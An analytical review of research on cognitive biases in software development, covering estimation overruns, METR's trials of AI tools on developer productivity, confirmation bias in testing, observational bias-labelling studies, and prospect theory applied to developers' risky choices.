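Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, argue that overoptimistic predictions need not come from an optimistic disposition. Part of the problem is that "estimate" has several meanings. Suppose a task is equally likely to take 8, 10, 12, 20 or 30 hours. The best case is 8 hours, the mean is 16, and the median is 12, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Allowing 20 hours gives an 80% chance of finishing in time. The consultant Tom DeMarco, quoted in Aranda's thesis, thought that professionals usually give the most optimistic figure that is still possible. A manager who has to announce a date wants something closer to 20, so the project will look late even if the professional and the manager are both right about the task.

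Adding up sensible estimates can also produce an overrun. If ten tasks each have a median of 12 hours and a mean of 16, a developer who gives the median for each will plan for 120 hours, but the expected total is 160. On average, the project takes a third longer than planned. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but a task can run over its estimate by much more than it can come in under it, so a realistic total has to be the sum of the means.

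Competitive bidding can also lead to overruns, even when firms are not optimistic on average. Jørgensen once asked six programming firms to estimate the same job and then hired them all to do it, and their estimates varied a great deal. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours whoever does it, and six firms make estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 200 hours. The lowest of the six will be about 750 hours on average. A client who always takes the lowest bid therefore picks the firm that happened to underestimate most, and will see overruns of about a third.

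Firms can also bid low on purpose. A low bid may maximise a firm's expected utility if the firm expects to charge for later changes or needs the work to keep its staff busy. Such a bid is weak evidence of what the firm's developers believe. These explanations fit projects that firms win by competition much better than tasks that a team estimates for itself, so researchers who want to study judgement should look at the tasks that teams estimate for themselves.

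Estimates used as promises create a different problem by changing the work. A team that has promised 10 days may skip tests to meet the date, and one that has promised 20 may polish the interface. Aranda cites Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick's argument that estimates can be self-fulfilling in this way. The hours a project takes therefore depend partly on the estimate, which weakens the advantage that estimates seemed to have over other judgements. An anchored estimate can look accurate afterwards because the team adjusted the work to fit it.

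Any of these causes could produce the usual overrun of 30% to 40%, so the overrun alone does not show that developers are biased. The experiments on anchoring are better evidence because they compare groups who saw the same project. Anchoring and optimism also have different remedies. In planning poker, team members reveal their estimates at the same time, which keeps them from anchoring on the first one but does nothing about optimism, as Mohanani, Salman and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017).

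### Believed and measured speed with AI tools

Developers can also misjudge how long finished work took them. The clearest evidence is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly of a couple of hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

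The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the effect of the tool, which is much harder to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. A rational agent with such poor feedback could hold a false belief for a long time, though not with much confidence.

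Developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed that developers using it spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. A developer who prefers an easy two hours to a hard hour and 40 minutes is rational to use the tool, though not to believe that it saves time. Anchoring may also have played a part, since the developers' estimate of 20% was close to their earlier forecast of 24%, but every developer made forecasts, so there was no group without forecasts for comparison.

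The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers reported their own times. It was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, on large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. METR had trouble repeating the measurement with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Joel Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

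METR thinks that the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Lower pay of $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

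METR's newest design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't withhold tasks they dislike. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot had no group without AI, it measures how much the tools have improved rather than how much they help. Still, an improvement of that size makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to working with AI now.

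The estimate of the gap between belief and measurement is harder to update. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median belief that AI made people three times as fast. The same people thought it had multiplied the value of their work by a median of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do quick but less important tasks, such as building a low-priority dashboard. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated them. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. They may have corrected for the bias or anchored on the earlier result.

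METR knew of only one study that had compared beliefs and measurements for the same developers, its own from 2025, so nobody can say whether developers with current tools still overestimate the gain, or by how much. Developers may also be right about their own speed but wrong about the project's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive, but that not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A developer who promises a feature in half the time because the coding takes half as long has not allowed for the time a colleague needs to review it.

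## Biases observed in developers' daily work

Researchers can measure the error in a project estimate once the project is finished, but they have no such check for most of a developer's other work. Nobody knows the right number of tests for a login page or the right moment to give up on a fix, so researchers who look for biases in these decisions have to set their own standard.

Mohanani and colleagues mapped research on cognitive biases in software engineering up to the end of 2016 and found 65 articles on 37 biases. Anchoring appears in 26 of the articles, confirmation bias in 23 and overconfidence in 16, while 21 of the biases appear in only one or two. Eighteen articles had no data of their own. Thirty used experiments, but Mohanani and colleagues found no replications.

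The theory was weak too. Researchers often use separate names for what may be a single tendency to give too much weight to whatever has already caught a person's attention. They call it anchoring when the focus is a number, default bias when it is an option already filled in, and status quo bias when it is the current state of affairs. When two members of the team sorted the 37 biases into broad categories from earlier work, they agreed only 55% of the time. Some articles misused terms. One treated Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, as a tendency to start work late.

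The confusion makes it hard even for careful reviewers to combine results. Mohanani and colleagues cite the same study of professionals searching software documentation under two headings. Under availability bias, they write that prior knowledge helped people search better overall, but under confirmation bias they write that its net effect was negative.

Some of the standards for calling a decision biased are also doubtful. In one study, designers fixated more on a list of desired features when it was called "requirements" than when it was presented more loosely as "ideas". Psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond differently to formally identical problems. But the two lists differ for a designer who takes "requirement" to mean something the client insists on.

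### Tests that should pass

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than evidence against it. In testing, it shows up as a preference for tests that check that a program works over tests that try to break it. If a form should accept ages from 18 to 120, for example, entering 30 and 65 checks that it works, while entering 17, −1 or "abc" tries to break it. A developer who enters only valid ages will miss any fault in how the form handles bad input. Teasley and colleagues found in the 1990s that testers were four times as likely to choose tests of the first kind as tests of the second (cited in Çalıklı and Bener, 2013, *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*).

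Çalıklı and Bener measured confirmation bias in developers themselves rather than in their tests, using puzzles by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the best-known puzzle, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule. Participants propose other triples, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel sure. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". But Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers, so participants could discover that this guess was too narrow only by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3. Çalıklı and Bener scored developers partly on how often they proposed such triples.

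They then used the scores to predict which parts of a program had defects, in four projects from a large Turkish telecommunications company and one from a maker of business software. The scores alone predicted defects about as well as measurements of the code or of how much it had changed. In earlier studies they had found that developers with more confirmation bias produced code with more defects.

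These studies are observational, because researchers cannot assign a developer a level of bias, and the scores may reflect something other than bias. In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (2015), Çalıklı and Bener found less bias among engineers with skills in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing. Such people might write better code for reasons largely unrelated to how they test it. The company may also matter. Çalıklı and Bener had earlier compared three groups of developers, and the two groups with the better scores also routinely wrote tests meant to make the code fail. If their managers required such tests, the requirement could explain both the lower defect rate and the better scores.

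Salman, Turhan and Vegas ran a controlled experiment, described in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* and included in Salman (2019). They asked 42 master's students in Finland to design tests for a music application from its written specification. Half the students had 30 minutes and the rest had 60. A test counted as confirming if it checked anything the specification mentioned, including how the program should reject bad input. It counted as disconfirming if it checked something the specification left out, such as what happens if the user moves to another city while the application is planning a trip to a concert.

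The researchers listed 18 possible confirming tests and 50 disconfirming ones. They measured each student's bias as the share of the confirming tests the student had thought of, minus the share of the disconfirming ones. Every student scored above zero, but the unequal lengths of the lists made that almost certain. A student who wrote five tests of each kind would score 5/18 − 5/50 = 0.18, and would need to write 14 disconfirming tests to reach zero. The students wrote about nine tests each in total. As with Tang and van Vliet's list of reasons, the length of the disconfirming list also depends on who took part, because the researchers added 13 of its 50 tests from the students' own answers.

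The plain counts are better evidence. Students wrote far fewer disconfirming tests than confirming ones, although their lecturers had encouraged them to test outside the specification. Even so, a tester with 18 documented behaviours to check and time for only nine tests has good reason to start with the documented behaviours. Suppose a test of a main feature has a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects every user, while a test of an odd case has a 20% chance of finding one that affects one user in 50. Weighted by the users affected, the first test has a value of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the second 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Testing the odd case is the better choice only if the tester is almost certain that the main feature works, or if the fault is a security hole, since one attacker is enough to exploit it.

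Time pressure made no significant difference in this experiment. The students with 30 minutes felt much more hurried, but those with an hour wrote only about one more test each, and nearly all of the extra tests were confirming. With only 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) added three replications and analysed all four experiments together. They found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias, although the results varied from site to site. In Salman's interviews with 12 practitioners, time pressure also emerged as a major cause of confirmatory testing.

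The finding that hurried testers drop unusual cases is ambiguous, because a tester who is choosing sensibly would also drop them when time is short. To show that hurried testers reason badly, researchers would need evidence that the testers drop tests worth more than the ones they keep.

Developers' preference for testing specified behaviour may come partly from the specification, which draws attention to whatever it mentions. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which ChatGPT 4 showed the same preference. Pride in the code or a wish to finish work early cannot directly explain this result, although the model may have learned the preference from tests that people wrote.

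### Ten developers at a start-up

None of the 65 articles in the mapping study had observed developers at their normal work. For *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (2022), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at an American start-up for up to an hour each. Six of the ten had two years' experience or less. The developers thought aloud as they worked, while one researcher sat beside them taking notes and another followed the recording from a separate room. A short interview followed.

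The researchers divided the recordings into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a program. They had sorted 28 of the mapping study's 37 biases into ten categories, and they labelled an action biased if it fitted at least one category. For example, one developer reused her own old style sheet instead of ready-made files from a popular project ("ownership"). Another left unused template code at the top of a new file ("resort to default"), and a third copied a function from the documentation without examining it ("superficial selection").

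By this method, 953 actions (46%) were biased. The abstract gives a figure of about 70%, but that seems to be the share of reversed actions that were biased.

A reversed action is one that the developer later had to undo, redo or discard. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated reversals as a sign that the developer had chosen a poor approach. Developers reversed 80% of the biased actions and 31% of the others. Biased actions that were later reversed took up 7,839 of the 21,407 seconds analysed (37%), though the article gives 34.5% in one place and "approximately 25%" in another. The researchers concluded that biases often disrupt development and waste a lot of time.

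In one case, a developer needed some of the data in a table but did not know the commands for querying it. He decided that the "easiest thing to do" was to collect the data himself. After 18 minutes he found this much harder than expected and went to learn the commands. He had clearly misjudged the work, much like people who underestimate how long a project will take.

An action that a developer later reverses was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a program fails, and the developer can either spend 10 minutes reading documentation that is sure to reveal the cause, or first try a guess that takes 1 minute and works 30% of the time. Guessing first is better because it takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes on average, even though the developer will have to undo 70% of the guesses. With these times, a guess is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of working. A developer who never reversed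 anything would probably be checking too much before each step. The 31% of unbiased actions that developers reversed may be mostly this kind of trial and error.

Comparing biased and unbiased actions would avoid this problem if the researchers had labelled the actions without knowing how they turned out, but the examples suggest that they did know. In the "optimism" example, a developer was proud of new code that then produced an error. In the "fixation" example, a developer kept changing function definitions when he only needed to reload his environment. If the code had worked, or if one of the definitions had been at fault, the same behaviour would probably have passed for justified confidence or persistence. Labelling in hindsight would produce a link between bias and reversal even if developers reasoned well. The article gives agreement figures for sorting the 28 biases into categories,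 but none for judging whether a particular action was biased, and it does not report whether the people who judged knew which actions the developer had later reversed.

The statistical tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the 2,084 actions, or all 21,407 seconds in the test on time, as independent. The data come from ten people, and a single wrong idea can lead to a long run of edits that the developer throws away together.

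Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that biases can save effort, since a familiar solution is often a good one. They counted only the harm because they could not tell how many actions a developer would have needed without the bias. The 16 developers they interviewed at three companies, 11 of them from the start-up, thought such biases were common. One said of the convenience category, "It happens all the time!" Developers probably do recognise the behaviour, but the researchers had already presented it to them as a bias, so the answers give little indication of whether it is an error.

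A stricter version of the study could show coders each recording only until just after an action, then ask whether the action was reasonable given what the developer knew. If developers still reversed far more of the actions that these coders called unreasonable, hindsight could not easily explain the link.

### Biases with AI assistants

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this method with people who use AI. Two of the researchers had also worked on the start-up study. The team watched seven students and seven professionals over video calls for an hour each while they worked on projects of their own choice. Of the 2,013 actions, 808 involved AI. All the participants used an AI chat window, most often ChatGPT, and some also used tools that complete code as they type. The results therefore apply to assistants that wait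 for a request or suggest the next few lines, and may not apply to agents that complete whole tasks alone.

The researchers began with the ten old categories, and the link between bias and reversal almost vanished:

| | Biased actions, share of total | Biased actions later reversed | Other actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, ten categories | 46% | 80% | 31% |
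| Zhou and colleagues, the same ten categories | 47% | 27% | 23% |
| Zhou and colleagues, new categories, actions with AI only | 56% | 30% | 29% |

The gap between the reversal rates of 27% and 23% was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues found this paradoxical. They had expected developers to reverse biased actions more often, because actions with AI were both more often biased than other actions (54% against 43%) and more often reversed (29% against 22%). They concluded that the old categories had missed biases specific to working with AI.

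The results are not paradoxical. If reversals depended only on whether the developer was using AI, and not on bias, the expected reversal rates would be 25.5% for biased actions and 24.7% for the rest. The gap is less than one percentage point because many unbiased actions also involved AI and many biased ones did not. The simpler reading is that the link in the start-up study did not replicate. The comparison is loose, since the people and tools were different and the researchers had nine types of action instead of five, but these differences alone are not enough reason to propose new biases.

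To find the missing biases, Zhou and colleagues combined the mapping study's 37 biases with Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, which gave them 239. With a cognitive psychologist, they removed duplicates and biases that seemed irrelevant to work with AI, then set aside 63 more as heuristics, logical fallacies or cognitive effects. They sorted the remaining 90 into 15 categories and went through the recordings again.

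With the longer list, the overall count of biased actions rose only from 949 to 983, while the share of actions with AI that were biased rose to 56%. The abstract mistakenly gives 56% as the share of biased actions that involved AI, which was 46%. The new categories were meant to explain the reversals but did not. Among actions with AI, developers reversed 30% of the biased ones and 29% of the others.

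The evidence is somewhat stronger for fixation, which means sticking to an early assumption after it has stopped being valid. Developers reversed 33 of the 76 AI actions with this label, or 43%. One participant got an error from code that ChatGPT had written to read a file. She blamed the environment and repeatedly ran copies of the same code before noticing that the file path was wrong. This looks like a real failure to learn from evidence. However, Zhou and colleagues looked at 13 categories, and the link between fixation and reversal, with a p-value of 0.007, would not be significant after correcting for that many tests. The link also partly follows from the definition, because people usually have to discard work based on an assumption that no longer holds.

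The most common label for actions with AI was "instant gratification" (156 actions), followed by "suggester preference" (102), which means trusting a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. One participant wanted a dashboard without dealing with HTML. He pasted in a complete solution from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors.

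Building a working dashboard in seven minutes is hard to call a failure. Any harm will come later. Suppose one pasted solution in twenty contains a hidden fault that takes two hours to fix and that a five-minute review would have caught. Skipping the review saves 5 minutes but loses 120/20 = 6 minutes on average, so it is a slight mistake. If only one in forty has such a fault, skipping is sensible. An hour of observation cannot show which case applies, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reversals within a session capture only some of the harm.

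Some labels are less plausible. Seven participants showed "humanization", or treating the AI as a person, with examples including typing "please" and "thank you". People can type "thank you" out of habit without believing that the program has feelings. Most developers the researchers later surveyed thought this behaviour had no effect on the work.

The categories can also label opposite choices as biased. A developer who accepts a suggestion without much thought shows suggester preference, while one who prefers their own code may show "self-preference". One category covers both optimism and pessimism. These labels would be justified if the researchers had a standard for how much to trust the AI in each case, based, for example, on how often its suggestions were correct. Without one, almost any decision will fit some bias on a list of 90.

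The survey has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues gave 22 developers recruited online a short scenario for each category and asked how often such things happen. More than half answered "often" or "always" for "resort to default" and for "conspiracy", which means seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none. The researchers saw neither in the 14 sessions. The developers may have seen them elsewhere, or the scenarios may have sounded familiar.

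Most of the 15 categories are new names or new groupings. "Preconceptions" became "belief confirmation" and "convenience" became "instant gratification", while fixation, default and memory kept similar names. All 90 biases came from existing lists, so the procedure could only show which known biases turn up in work with AI. Even suggester preference is based largely on automation bias, which psychologists described in airline pilots in the 1990s.

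Automation bias is an old bias, but it may matter more now that developers receive far more suggestions from machines than they did ten years ago. It may be the part of the new scheme most worth testing. An experimenter could show developers the same pieces of code, some correct and some faulty, and tell half of them that a colleague wrote the code and the other half that an AI did. If developers accepted more of the faulty code when they thought an AI wrote it, that would be evidence of a bias towards the machine that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the developers were thinking.

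## Choices under risk and over time

Theories of choice under risk and over time are more precise than lists of biases. They predict the smallest sure saving a developer will accept in place of a gamble, or how many days saved in five years will make up for a day spent now, and experiments can prove these predictions wrong.

### Prospect theory in numbers

Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) *Advances in Prospect Theory* sets out the version of their theory that most researchers now use. Unlike expected utility theory, it assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, such as their present situation, rather than the total they end up with. It also assumes that they multiply each value by a "decision weight" instead of the probability.

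The value of a gain of *x* is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of *x* is −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each further hour gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. The weight of a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These numbers are the median estimates from an experiment with 25 graduate students. They give the following weights:

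| Probability | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Certainty has a weight of 1, so raising the chance of a gain from 95% to 100% adds 0.21 to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds less than 0.03. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so the theory predicts that they take risks in some situations and avoid them in others. A developer will spend 5 hours on backups to remove a 5% chance of losing 100 hours of work, much as people buy insurance. But if abandoning a failing rewrite means a sure loss of 95 hours, the same developer will carry on for a 5% chance of losing nothing, despite a 95% chance of losing 100 hours.

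The 1992 version of prospect theory is called "cumulative" because it applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If a tool saves 6 hours with probability 10% and 3 hours with probability 40%, the weight of the 6 hours is w(0.1) = 0.19 and the weight of the 3 hours is w(0.5) − w(0.1) = 0.23. Weighting each probability separately, as the 1979 version did, could make an option look better than another that was at least as good in every respect.

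In the code review example, a manager chooses between 940 dollars for certain and a 95% chance of 1,000 dollars. The certain 940 dollars has a value of 940^0.88 = 413, and the gamble has a value of 0.79 × 1,000^0.88 = 346, so prospect theory predicts that the manager will take the 940 dollars. Expected utility theory with a square-root function predicts the same choice.

The theories differ more in the smallest sure sum the manager would accept. Under prospect theory, any sure sum above about 769 dollars beats the gamble, while the square-root manager would want at least 902.50. A more risk-averse utility function could also explain a manager who settles for 769 dollars. But if utility is a power of the amount, the exponent must be about 0.19, and an even chance of 1,000 dollars is then worth only about 28 dollars to this manager. Under prospect theory it is worth 374 dollars, which is much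 easier to believe. Telling the theories apart therefore requires comparing several choices by the same person.

### From test data to a manager's decision

*A Method to Assess and Argue for Practical Significance in Software Engineering*, by Torkar, Furia and colleagues, uses the code review example to introduce its larger aim of translating experimental results into terms that managers can act on. The data come from 35 testers, students and professionals, who looked for faults in the program jEdit in two 90-minute sessions. They explored the program freely in one session and wrote documented test cases in the other.

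The statistical model estimates the logarithm of the expected number of faults as a sum of terms for the method, the tester's experience and the individual tester. It also allows for the 18% of results in which a tester found nothing. The coefficient for documented test cases is −1.47, which multiplies the expected number of faults by e^−1.47, or 0.23. On average, the model predicts 8.3 faults with exploratory testing and 1.4 with test cases. Because the model is Bayesian, it also gives a probability for every possible number of faults, and these probabilities are necessary for applying a theory of risky choice.

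Torkar and colleagues then give each outcome a value of 150 dollars for each fault found, minus the tester's pay, and weight it by prospect theory's function. The result is 454 dollars for exploratory testing and 8 dollars for test cases.

This calculation uses very little of prospect theory. It values money linearly and leaves out loss aversion, so only the probability weights remain. The formula also weights the probability of each outcome separately instead of cumulatively. With ten equally likely outcomes, the weights would add up to almost 1.9, and the "average" would be nearly twice what it should be. The costs also contain an error. The typical result for test cases is a gain of 15.71 dollars, which is one fault minus one hour's pay, but the formula is meant to include three hours. With three, the gain becomes a loss of about 250 dollars. The correction doesn't change the ranking of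 the two methods, since both cost the same in pay.

A more basic problem is that prospect theory describes how people choose, while a manager who reads the summary wants advice. If the chance of a good result is 95%, the manager should hear 95%, not the decision weight of 0.79. That weight already includes the distortion the theory predicts, and the manager may distort it again. The normative fallacy treats a standard as a description, and using prospect theory to give advice makes the opposite mistake.

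Torkar and colleagues tried their method on 22 managers at two large Swedish companies, 18 of whom completed the questionnaire. Each manager read a conventional statistical summary of the testing experiment and a new one with the Bayesian results and the money values. The new summary did not change the decisions about exploratory testing, but the share who felt fairly or completely confident rose from 39% to 61%. Agreement on whether to use more experienced testers rose from 78% to 100%, and complete confidence rose from 6% to 39%. The group also spent about twice as long discussing the new summary.

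The money values alone could have produced this result. At the companies' suggestion, the summary put the value of a bug at 10,000 dollars and the hourly cost of junior and senior testers at 60 and 70 dollars. The model predicts that an experienced tester finds about 1.7 more faults, worth about 17,000 dollars, for an extra 30 dollars in pay, and almost any manager would agree to that with or without prospect theory.

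### Twenty developers and a sure saving

Kina and colleagues e-mailed open source developers a questionnaire about tools for writing a module that normally takes 10 hours. The 20 who replied had 21 years' experience on average. In three of the questions, one tool always saved 2 hours and the other was a gamble with a higher average saving. The table compares the answers with prospect theory, using its 1992 parameters, and with expected utility theory, using the function 1 − e^(−0.35x) for *x* hours saved. The sure 2 hours are worth 1.84 under the first theory and 0.50 under the second.

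| The gamble | Average saving | Chose the sure 2 hours | Gamble's value in prospect theory | Gamble's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 13 of 20 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| 70% chance of saving 4, 30% of losing 1 | 2.5 hours | 14 of 20 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 90% chance of saving 6, 10% of losing 4 | 5 hours | 13 of 20 | 2.15 | 0.48 |

Kina and colleagues conclude that developers show the certainty effect, Kahneman and Tversky's term for the extra appeal of a sure outcome, and so do not always maximise the expected saving. The second claim is true, since 13 people turned down a gamble with a higher average saving. But a risk-averse developer who maximises expected utility would do that too. The utility function in the table fits the majority's choice in all three questions. Prospect theory gets the last one wrong unless a loss counts about 2.8 times as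 much as a gain instead of 2.25. The function was picked to fit the answers, so its fit gives expected utility little support, but it does show that the answers are not enough to distinguish the theories.

The sample is also too small to establish what most developers prefer. If developers in general were evenly split, there would still be a 13% chance that 13 or more of 20 would choose the sure tool. The survey would have needed about 85 replies to detect a true share of 65% reliably.

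A real test of the certainty effect asks each developer two questions. The first offers a choice between a tool that saves 2 hours for sure and one with a 50% chance of saving 5. The second divides both probabilities by five, giving a 20% chance of saving 2 hours or a 10% chance of saving 5. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers the 2 hours in the first question should also prefer them in the second, whatever their utility function, because 0.2 × u(2) is greater than 0.1 × u(5) exactly when u(2) is greater than 0.5 × u(5). Prospect theory predicts a switch, because its values in the second question are 0.48 for the 2 hours and 0.77 for the 5. Some people will switch through carelessness, so the researcher should compare how many switch from the smaller saving to the larger with how many switch the other way. Mistakes that are equally common in both questions would produce about as many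 switches in each direction.

Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of problems of this kind, set in their own field. In the first, the managers chose between 25,000 dollars for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid 25,000 for a change below 30 points, nothing from 30 to 35, and 75,000 above that. Most (68%) took the certain money. The second problem removed the 25,000 for a change below 30 points from both options, and 77% now preferred the chance of 75,000. At least 53% of the managers made both of these choices, a pattern that violates independence and that no utility function fits.

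Kina and colleagues also looked for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn. In the survey's version, one tool had a 70% chance of saving 4 hours and a 30% chance of adding 1 hour, and the other saved between 0 and 2 hours with unknown probabilities. Eleven of the 20 respondents chose the tool with known odds, which they read as a sign of ambiguity aversion. But that tool saves 2.5 hours on average and the other can never save more than 2, so someone who doesn't mind ambiguity also has a good reason to choose it.

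Another pair of questions produced the opposite result. When the gamble was a known 50% chance of saving 5 hours, 7 of the 20 developers preferred it to a sure saving of 2 hours. When the gamble would save between 0 and 5 hours with unknown odds, 11 preferred it. Those 11 may have guessed that the odds were better than even, or that a typical saving would be 3 or 4 hours.

The survey ended by repeating the questions with respondents in the role of a manager whose team would get a worse evaluation if the module took more than 10 hours. Kina and colleagues report that the answers barely changed and conclude that the role makes little difference. In the second and third gambles, though, a manager who cared only about the evaluation would choose the sure tool, and 14 of 20 did so both times. The remaining six either cared about something else or ignored the new instructions.

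### One delay described in two ways

Prospect theory predicts a preference for sure things and, more surprisingly, that rewording a question will change people's choices if it moves the reference point from which they judge outcomes. Expected utility theory predicts no change, because the outcomes stay the same.

Graf-Vlachy (2023), in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, tested the prediction on contributors to 29 Apache projects. Of the 1,390 he reached by e-mail, 124 finished the survey. They imagined a project about to miss its deadline by 6 weeks. Cutting non-essential features was certain to reduce the delay. Simplifying the architecture had a one in three chance of eliminating the delay, but otherwise would cause performance problems and save no time.

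Each developer read one of two wordings, assigned at random. The first described gains: cutting features would "recover 2 weeks", and the new architecture might recover all 6. The second described delays: the project would finish 4 weeks late after cutting features, and either on time or 6 weeks late with the new architecture. Of the developers who read about gains, 7 of 63 (11%) chose the new architecture, compared with 19 of 61 (31%) of those who read about delays. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but its true size could be from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

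Because the developers were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence in software engineering that developers' choices under risk depend on how the options are described. The effect is in the direction prospect theory predicts, but the theory overestimates how many developers gamble. With the 1992 parameter estimates, the sure 4-week delay has a value of −7.6 and the gamble −6.1, which implies that most developers in the second group would gamble. More than two thirds did not. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, 78% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths.

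The performance problems may explain part of this gap. Graf-Vlachy treats the options as having the same expected outcome and concludes that developers are highly risk averse. The average delay is 4 weeks either way, but the gamble also carries a two in three chance of a slow program, so a developer who cares about the program's speed should prefer to cut features even without any aversion to risk. The performance problems affect both groups equally, so they do not weaken the finding about wording. Some developers may also have read "recover 2 weeks" as a minimum, as people often do with such numbers, which would make the sure option better than the equivalent option in the other wording.

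Two older studies also give some support to prospect theory. Lauer (1996), in *Software Project Managers’ Risk Preferences*, gave 68 project managers a questionnaire designed to distinguish prospect theory from expected utility theory. Their answers fitted prospect theory better, but varied more from person to person than either theory assumes. Fogelström, Barney and colleagues (2009), in *When Product Managers Gamble with Requirements*, found that students avoided risk when choosing among commercial requirements, such as features that customers want, and took more risk with requirements for internal quality.

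Fogelström and colleagues had predicted this pattern from prospect theory. The prediction depends on which requirements count as gains and which as ways of avoiding losses, but the theory doesn't specify this. A team could see faster code as an improvement or as fixing a defect. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice. A researcher who chooses the reference point after seeing the data can make prospect theory fit almost anything, so studies like these are convincing only if the researchers choose it beforehand.

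### How well the theory has held up

The basic choice patterns behind prospect theory replicate well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern for 94% of the items, although the effects were often smaller. The choices were hypothetical, as in 1979.

The full mathematical model has a weaker record. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* uses paid choices between lotteries to check whether the evidence for the model is as strong as its supporters believe. Laboratory losses usually come out of money that participants have just received, and most participants seem to have judged the net payment, treating a loss as a smaller gain. If so, their reference point was not the one the theory assumes.

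Loss aversion is the most disputed part. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam re-examined the early studies that Kahneman and Tversky relied on and found that people gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to small ones. The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker went further, arguing that losses do not generally matter more than gains and that much of the supposed evidence, such as people's reluctance to trade away what they own, reflects inertia. The blogger Jason Collins, himself a critic of much behavioural research, reviews these arguments in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* and is not fully persuaded, least of all by Gal and Rucker's stronger claims. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues supports his caution. From 607 published estimates, it puts the average weight of a loss at just under twice that of an equal gain.

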